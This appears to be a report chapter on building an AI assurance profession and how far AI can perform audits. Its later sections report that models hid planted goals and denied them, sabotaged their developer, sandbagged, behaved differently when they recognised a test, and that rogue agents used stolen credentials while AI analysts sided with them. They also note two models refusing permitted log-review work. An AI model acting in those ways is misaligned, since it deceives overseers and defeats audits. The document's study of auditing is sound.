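In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to begin this work for AI. BCS leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, complete the core group. The consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group led by techUK.

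The consortium has an initial term of one year and five workstreams, each with something to deliver in that time.

| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
| Information access | A list of what assurance providers need to see for different services |
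| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to make the framework work across borders |
| Building the profession | Recommendations for growth and a paper on future professionalisation |

BCS has published this plan since the launch, but without a draft of the code or the skills framework. The consortium also has to consider who belongs to the profession, including how to treat people who check their own employer's AI. techUK expects that a certification scheme will probably start with auditing because it is the most mature part of the field.

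The members know standards and professional registration well, but some also have a stake in the result. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government chose it to lead the group. BSI sells AI certification and will help write the skills framework that its competitors' staff may have to meet. Other firms have only an advisory role, through the industry group. Publishing drafts for comment would help outsiders see whether the requirements favour existing providers.

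### Accrediting auditors of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues want the organisations that evaluate AI to create an accreditation programme with several tiers, endorsements for specialities and penalties for poor work. A single general certificate would be weak evidence that someone can audit Wexcombe. For example, a firm with a basic accreditation for AAL-1 audits and an endorsement in cybersecurity would need a partner with an endorsement in biology to assess Wexcombe's claim about biological weapons.

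Endorsements would also help recruit the university researchers whom Brundage and colleagues hope to attract. A microbiologist could qualify to judge one kind of test and work under a lead auditor without first spending years learning to audit corporate governance.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They want it to adapt as quickly as a private organisation. That may be difficult if officials have to approve every revision, so the government might approve broad requirements and let the non-profit update the detailed tests.

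Revoking accreditation is a weak threat when there are few auditors. If only three organisations can test for biological risks, removing one could delay audits for every developer, and the oversight body might tolerate poor work to avoid the delay. The body would also need experts who understand the tests but do not work for the firms they are judging. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks of audit quality in the meantime. Money from AI companies would need the same safeguards as any other payment by an auditee.

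Illinois has no licence or register for AI auditors and will need accreditation or something similar by 2028. The attorney general could use a respected accreditation to judge whether a developer had hired a suitable auditor.

### Joining a controls examination to technical tests

For ordinary business systems, two organisations are trying to combine skills that few individuals have. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, have announced a joint offering. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The certification includes quarterly technical tests.

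At Larkfield, the accountant could check whether the risk manager approved each change to the agent's instructions, while the technical team tried the fake note. This division makes sense because neither has to learn the other's job. Quarterly tests are much better than yearly ones, but they would still cover only four of the year's twelve versions if Larkfield changed its instructions every month.

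Desai calls the offering promising but cautions that better methods are not enough without qualified, independent assessors. Desai thinks neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. AIUC has mixed incentives because it loses money as an insurer if the tests miss a costly fault, but gains as the owner of the standard when more companies pass.

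### Setting a bar before the methods are settled

Critics of early credentials reasonably argue that an exam written today may teach methods that are out of date in two years, and that people who have paid for a certificate have a reason to defend what it taught them. They also argue that entry rules can exclude people with the right skills. The specialist who fooled Larkfield's agent could not get the AAIA without an audit or accounting qualification, but an accountant who advises on IT could get it without ever having attacked an AI system. This matters most for frontier audits, where excluding a few people could leave nobody to do the work.

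Leaving auditors unchecked also carries risks, because customers who cannot recognise a good audit will tend to choose a cheap one. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* describes firms racing to advertise AI audits and raises the prospect of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells accredited certification, so it benefits from this concern, but others share it. The UK government considers the quality of available services unclear and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

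A minimum qualification standard would not solve every problem. Gujarat recertified its pollution auditors every two years, but many still reported false readings because the plants they audited chose and paid them. A certificate can make matters worse if it leads customers to trust an auditor who lacks independence.

The best compromise is probably to set rules on conduct now and be more cautious about prescribing methods. Auditors can disclose conflicts, keep evidence and state the limits of their work whatever tests they use. Entry rules should leave room for specialists, so that someone skilled at attacking AI systems can contribute without training as an accountant. ISO/IEC 42006 applies most of its skill requirements to each auditor, but the general standard lets technical experts assist under an auditor's direction. Credentials should also expire unless holders show they have kept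 up with new systems.

Examiners could test practical skill, for example, by giving every candidate the same chat agent with ten planted faults, including one like Larkfield's fake note, and counting how many each candidate finds. This would cost more than a multiple-choice exam, and examiners would have to change the faults regularly because candidates would share the answers.

The same exercise could show whether an existing certificate is worth requiring by law. Researchers could compare 50 certificate holders with 50 experienced testers who lack it. If the holders found no more faults and wrote no better reports, requiring the certificate would reduce the number of auditors without improving audits.

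## How much audit work AI can do

Researchers test AI auditors by planting faults in a system and counting how many they find. Published results suggest that AI can already do much of an audit's reading and testing. But it misses some serious faults and flags many harmless ones, so people have to check its work.

### Which tasks AI can take over

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divided audit work into tasks AI can do alone, tasks in which it assists a person, and tasks reserved for people. They worked out the division with three e-commerce practitioners and built a system for auditing shopping chatbots. In this system, AI agents suggest attacks, flag possible failures, draft each report and combine the finished reports. People decide what to test, what counts as a failure and which findings need action.

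A similar division would work for Larkfield's audit.

| Task | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | Suggest criteria from past complaints | Agree how many wrong balances are tolerable and whose interests the audit covers |
| Evidence | Read every log and match each change to its approval | Decide whether a record is genuine and pursue what is missing |
| Testing | Write attacks, run them and score the answers | Check some of the scores and judge how serious each failure is |
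| Interviews | Suggest questions | Win people's trust and notice what they avoid |
| Report | Draft findings | Decide what matters, hear objections and sign |
| Follow-up | Watch for new model versions and rising error rates | Decide whether a change makes a finding out of date |

An AI model would help Larkfield's auditor mainly by checking more records. The auditor's sample of 20 changes to the agent's instructions gave only a rough idea of how many changes lacked approval, but a model could check every change in the log. It could also compare every chat in May with the ledger, though if it caught only 80% of wrong figures, reading more chats would not raise that rate.

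Interviews are harder to hand over to AI than document review. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He thinks a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. AI makes them more useful than that, but they may not explain why a manager overruled a warning.

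An AI model also can't be held responsible for a conclusion, since it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. A person has to take responsibility, and that person needs to do more than approve the model's draft, but there is a real risk that they won't. Park and colleagues had 71 auditors attack a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. AI help raised the average success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

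### Routine checks of company records

Financial auditing is a good test of how well AI handles routine records. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contains files for six fictional companies, an average of 179 for each, and 45 workpapers to complete. Workpapers are spreadsheets where junior auditors record their checks and conclusions. Eleven frontier models each tried every workpaper eight times.

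The best model passed 69% of its attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 workpapers. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have passed all eight on about two. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain workpapers, so an audit firm can learn which jobs to give the model. A pass does not guarantee good work, because graders checked only about ten points in each workpaper.

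### Searching models for hidden behaviours

Auditors of frontier developers have a harder task, because they may need to find a harmful tendency that nobody has described to them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that the company tested on models with planted tendencies:

- An investigator searched for a hidden goal. One agent working alone found it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.
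- A test-builder wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A third agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same puzzle it used for the test, so the 13% and 42% may be flattering.

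According to Anthropic, testers often build a scenario, run the model, read the transcripts and combine the results by hand. In October 2025 the company released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this work. An "auditor" model simulates the scenario and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Anthropic reports that in a trial on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour. The trial could not show how much Petri missed, because nobody knew how much misbehaviour there was to find.

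Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often a similar agent finds hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It found the behaviour about 37% of the time through conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best set of tools, in which another model writes varied prompts.

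These results are a better general guide than the 2025 ones because they cover many more behaviours. But the scoring was generous, since the agent could make up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The agent also made poor use of good tools, often trying a useful one only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, and it pursued false leads.

Tools for examining a model's internals did less well on average but helped a lot in some cases. One raised the agent's success at detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models. An auditor with white-box access therefore has good reason to use it.

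A newer method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, has had more success in a smaller test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that the method worked on all seven AuditBench models in the final experiment. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their planted behaviour, so the test left out the models whose behaviour was faintest.

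Human auditors still make a large difference. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic judged five models without knowing that three had learned to sabotage the company. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The AI had flagged the damning transcripts individually, but lost them when it summarised thousands of others. The saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, so a model that had might have escaped both the AI and the researcher.

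### Reading agents' logs

Auditors can use AI models to read the long logs that AI agents leave of their work. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on logs that human reviewers had already labelled for METR. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the cases in which an agent cheated on its task and around 80% of those in which an agent hid its abilities. In most of the cases of hidden abilities, researchers had instructed the agent to hide them.

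A false-alarm rate of 5% can create a lot of work. Suppose Wexcombe has 10,000 logs, and agents hid their abilities in 100 of them. The AI auditor would flag 80 of those and 495 harmless logs (5% of 9,900), so only about one flag in seven would be correct. At ten minutes each, a person would need 96 hours to review the 575 flagged logs. That is far less than the 1,667 hours needed to read all 10,000, but the auditor would miss 20 real cases.

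Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where an auditor must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common a problem is. An auditor who knows both error rates can calculate from the 575 flags that the true rate is 1%. The auditor must know those error rates precisely, though, because if the false-alarm rate were 5.75%, the same 575 flags would be consistent with no hidden abilities.

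Reducing the computing used for an audit can also mean missing more unsafe behavior. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe logs, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe ones, and used about 47,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run. A version that called the auditor less often used 29% fewer tokens before tuning, but detected only 37.0% of unsafe logs and raised slightly more false alarms.

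### Shared blind spots

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack tested AI auditors under real conditions. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. Splitting the text evenly, each would have had to read the equivalent of more than 550 novels a day to finish. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

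Some of these agents sided with the agents they were investigating. One failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another suggested that even this account might be too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", a reference to an unauthorised message board where the rogue agents were plotting.

METR noticed these errors but warned that it may have missed others. It did part of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company under investigation. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes, so a second opinion from one is less useful. Suppose two AI auditors each miss 20% of faults. Together they will miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20% if they miss the same faults.

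Using a model from another developer should help. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 checked the work of agents built on GPT models. It agreed with 90% of their decisions when they screened studies and 83% when they reviewed them in full, and it found no wrong figures in data from 30 papers. By the formula for clean trials, that result is still consistent with errors in up to 9.5% of papers. Comparing the models' answers also can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

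### Tools that come from the auditee

Even an auditor who avoids the audited company's models may depend on its other tools. Anthropic built Petri, an AI testing tool, and says it has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Outside auditors who ran the same scenarios could miss the same problems the company missed. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic therefore no longer directly controls the tool, and auditors can add their own scenarios because the code is public.

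A developer's safety settings can also stop an auditor's work. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to examine the logs in Hall and Thompson's study. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept the original wording to compare results fairly. An auditor with a deadline needs to know beforehand that its tools won't refuse the work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. This might let an auditor learn something from Wexcombe's most secret files without creating another way to leak them. But a summary can leave out the one damaging message, as Anthropic's automated auditor did with two saboteurs. The auditor should therefore choose the model and the questions, and plant a few known problems in the files to check whether the summary mentions them.

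### Models that recognise a test

A test is much less informative if the model knows it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Petri's simulated scenarios can look artificial. Anthropic had a judge model compare transcripts of simulated coding audits with real ones and choose the more realistic. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would choose the simulated transcript about 50% of the time. It did so 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditing agent could use real instructions, tools and code. These materials belong to the companies that deploy the model, so auditors' access agreements need to cover them.

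Krywko reports related findings from Transluce, which in August 2026 gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is "no longer visible" in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

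Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt is less convinced by random samples of real use, because they don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Simulated tests and sampling serve different purposes, so an auditor could run simulated tests before a release and sample real use afterwards. Sampling would be a poor way to discover that a model helps with biological weapons, since the harm might already have happened.

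*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If that reasoning becomes less revealing, detection rates measured on older models will overstate how well monitoring works on newer ones.

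### How automation changes staffing

If AI removes 60% of the work from a 600-hour audit, the audit takes 240 hours, and the same staff can do 2.5 times as many audits (600 ÷ 240). The 60% is an assumption, and the table shows one way to reach it.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scope and criteria | 50 | 45 |
| Reading evidence | 150 | 35 |
| Testing and scoring | 200 | 45 |
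| Interviews and judging controls | 90 | 70 |
| Drafting, corrections and final report | 110 | 45 |
| Total | 600 | 240 |

Setting the scope and interviewing would grow from 23% to 48% of the auditors' time. Firms would need relatively more people with the experience to question a manager and fewer to read files. This could cause a shortage of experienced auditors later, because junior auditors learn to judge evidence partly by reading files.

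False alarms could reduce the saving. If the audit included Wexcombe's 10,000 logs and the 240 hours did not allow for false alarms, dismissing 495 false alarms would add about 83 hours. The same staff could then do only about 1.9 times as many audits. Computing is another cost. METR used $400,000 in model credits, which would pay for 2,000 hours of an auditor's time at $200 an hour.

### Why cheaper audits may increase demand

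On the earlier staffing estimate, 5,000 audits a year would need 2,000 auditors if each audit took 600 hours, but only 800 if AI cut that to 240. This assumes customers and regulators keep asking for the same audits. If audits became much cheaper, Larkfield's bank might reasonably want one every quarter, since the agent's instructions change every month. Auditing 5,000 systems four times a year would require 3,200 auditors even at 240 hours per audit, more than the 2,000 needed without AI.

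Buyers may also want deeper audits. The bank could have auditors use the 360 saved hours to check phone calls, chats in other languages and whether borrowers are treated equally, which Larkfield's first audit left out. In that case, the number of auditors would not fall. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, partly to allow continuous monitoring. They also want the leading developers to move to higher levels of assurance.

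Recent proposals for overseeing frontier developers would also need more people. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give outside verifiers advance access to models and the power to question companies. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for oversight on that scale. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise "that role can't be audited". AI may reduce how many people each speciality needs, but by this standard an audit team would still need an expert in every one.

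In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. According to Krywko, the evaluators at Anthropic would see about as much as its internal risk teams do and could publish their findings. Chiodo called Amodei's view "extremely naive" and warned that evaluators who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Giving more of the audit work to AI would not necessarily avoid this problem, since METR's AI analysts also adopted the views of the agents they were studying.

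Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact findings that are proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial question. Faster analysis would not help readers if the most important findings were redacted.
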